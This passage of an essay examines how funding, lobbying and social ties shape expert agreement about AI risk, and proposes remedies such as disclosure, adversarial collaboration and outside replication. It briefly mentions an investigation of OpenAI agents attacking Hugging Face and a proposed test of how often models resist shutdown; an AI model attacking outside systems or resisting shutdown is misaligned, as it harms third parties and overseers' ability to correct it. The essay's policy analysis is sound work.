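Companies also control what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher there said it was much easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. Industry influence extends to university researchers too. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes two scholars who think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science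 publications. NeurIPS also relies on company money.

All sides now spend on politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump. The super PACs call safety advocates "doomers" and accuse them of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on online content about AI safety. That programme would come to $1.2 million a year, compared with the $26 million Meta spent on lobbying in 2025. Haas would class paid videos as campaigning, even when researchers commission them.

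### Fellows in Congress and advisers in London

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, called this covert influence. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight said that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

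The Horizon Institute, which runs the fellowships, replied that it does not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for ideology. The New American, a partisan magazine that retold the Politico story, reports Open Philanthropy's reply that Horizon is a separate organisation and that the funder has no say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Even if both replies are true, a programme that doesn't screen for ideology may attract mostly people who already share the funder's concerns. But Congress accepts such fellows largely because it has too few specialists of its own, and their presence in an office doesn't show that they changed anything.

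Britain's AI taskforce raised similar questions. Byline Times (2023) reported that Christiano, a member, had advised Open Philanthropy when it made a grant to OpenAI, where he worked at the time. The government did not respond when asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. Rishi Sunak, who set up the taskforce as prime minister, later sought official advice on a paid post with Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025). He did so almost two years after the Bletchley summit, so the application is weak evidence of why he held the summit.

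### How funding could produce agreement

Funding can distort the apparent balance of expert opinion even if it never changes anyone's mind. Suppose 30 of 100 AI researchers fear a catastrophe. A funder who wants to prevent one pays 20 of them, and two of the other researchers, to study the problem full-time. About 91 percent of the full-time specialists are now worried, compared with 30 percent of the original group. A minister who consults only the specialists will hear near-consensus because of whom the funder chose to pay.

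Social ties can make this worse. Transformer describes researchers, funders and company employees who share offices, friends and sometimes homes in a few cities. If one of them makes a mistake, the others may be slow to notice it. McLean's interviewees, who belong to the community, listed insularity and a lack of independent thought among its mistakes.

AI companies may also gain from alarm. Warning that a product could end civilisation implies that the product is extremely powerful, and lets a company present itself as the responsible one to build it. The New American quotes the AI researcher Deborah Raji, who argues that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to comply. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Anthropic's early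 investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's most influential donors.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser, goes further, claiming that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy turned Americans against AI (Fortune, 2025). His evidence is a poll in which 83 percent of people in China and 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that gap to show what effect the money had. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

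### What the funding does not explain

Some people have given up good jobs to issue warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023, citing his concerns about AI, and Coxon left Anthropic in 2026. Resignations like these are hard to explain as marketing. However, people who resign may now be giving up less, because Coefficient is looking for people at AI companies who could start their own safety projects, and has money to fund them.

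What the speaker asks for also matters. An established company might welcome a licensing system that keeps out competitors, but it would lose a great deal from a long halt. An employee who calls for a halt therefore speaks against the company's interest much more clearly than one who says only that AI is dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who campaigns on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the movement may be "too cozy" with AI companies and reluctant to propose measures that would really hurt those companies.

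Sceptics have financial ties too. LeCun worked for Meta, and Barnett and colleagues published their critique on the website of Mechanize, their own AI company. Dismissing every expert with industry ties would leave few people to consult on either side.

A claim can be true whoever paid for the research behind it. If a researcher publishes an experiment's methods and results, critics can repeat it regardless of who funded it. Funding matters more when people have to take an expert's word, as they do with a personal estimate that extinction is 20 percent likely. Legislators mostly have to take experts' word, so experts' independence matters more to them than to scientists who can repeat the experiments.

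The ozone researchers were not independent of interested parties either, since governments and the chemical industry both funded their work. But these funders did not all want the same answer, and the instruments NASA flew into the ozone hole would have recorded the same chlorine levels whoever had paid for them. AI safety researchers have a narrower range of funders, and many of their claims are about systems nobody can measure yet.

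### How to make the agreement more independent

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Transformer tells its readers that Coefficient is its main funder, which helps them judge its article on the field's insularity. Similar disclosure would help readers judge outside investigations. Redwood's chief scientist helped examine the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, in what Coefficient calls an independent investigation, and readers should also know how much Coefficient gives Redwood. But disclosing a shared funder does not provide a different one.

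Governments could supply some of the money, though Transformer reports that American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Public money also carries risks, because a new administration can change an institute's purpose. Relying on several funders is still safer than relying on one, since researchers who displease one can turn to another.

Funders can also pay people to disagree with them. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that might change its views on AI and received 135 entries. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its work on experts' and forecasters' estimates of existential risk. Such prizes are better than funding only people who already agree, but the funder still decides which criticisms win.

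Adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together, avoids that problem. It may not produce agreement, since the forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 barely moved towards each other. But it could produce shared tests of validity, which the field needs more than agreement. For example, a safety researcher and a sceptic could agree on the wording of a shutdown test and write down how often each expects a model to resist shutdown. A third team could then run the test.

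Replication by outsiders would probably add the most. Suppose 20 safety researchers are equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, they are worth about 1.9 independent experts. Adding 20 more from the same community would raise the number only to 1.95, while adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.9.

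Outsiders can't repeat many AI safety experiments without access to models that companies control. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure, so that researchers can let others check their work without making dangerous or confidential details public. Companies would have to agree to this, or a law would have to require it.
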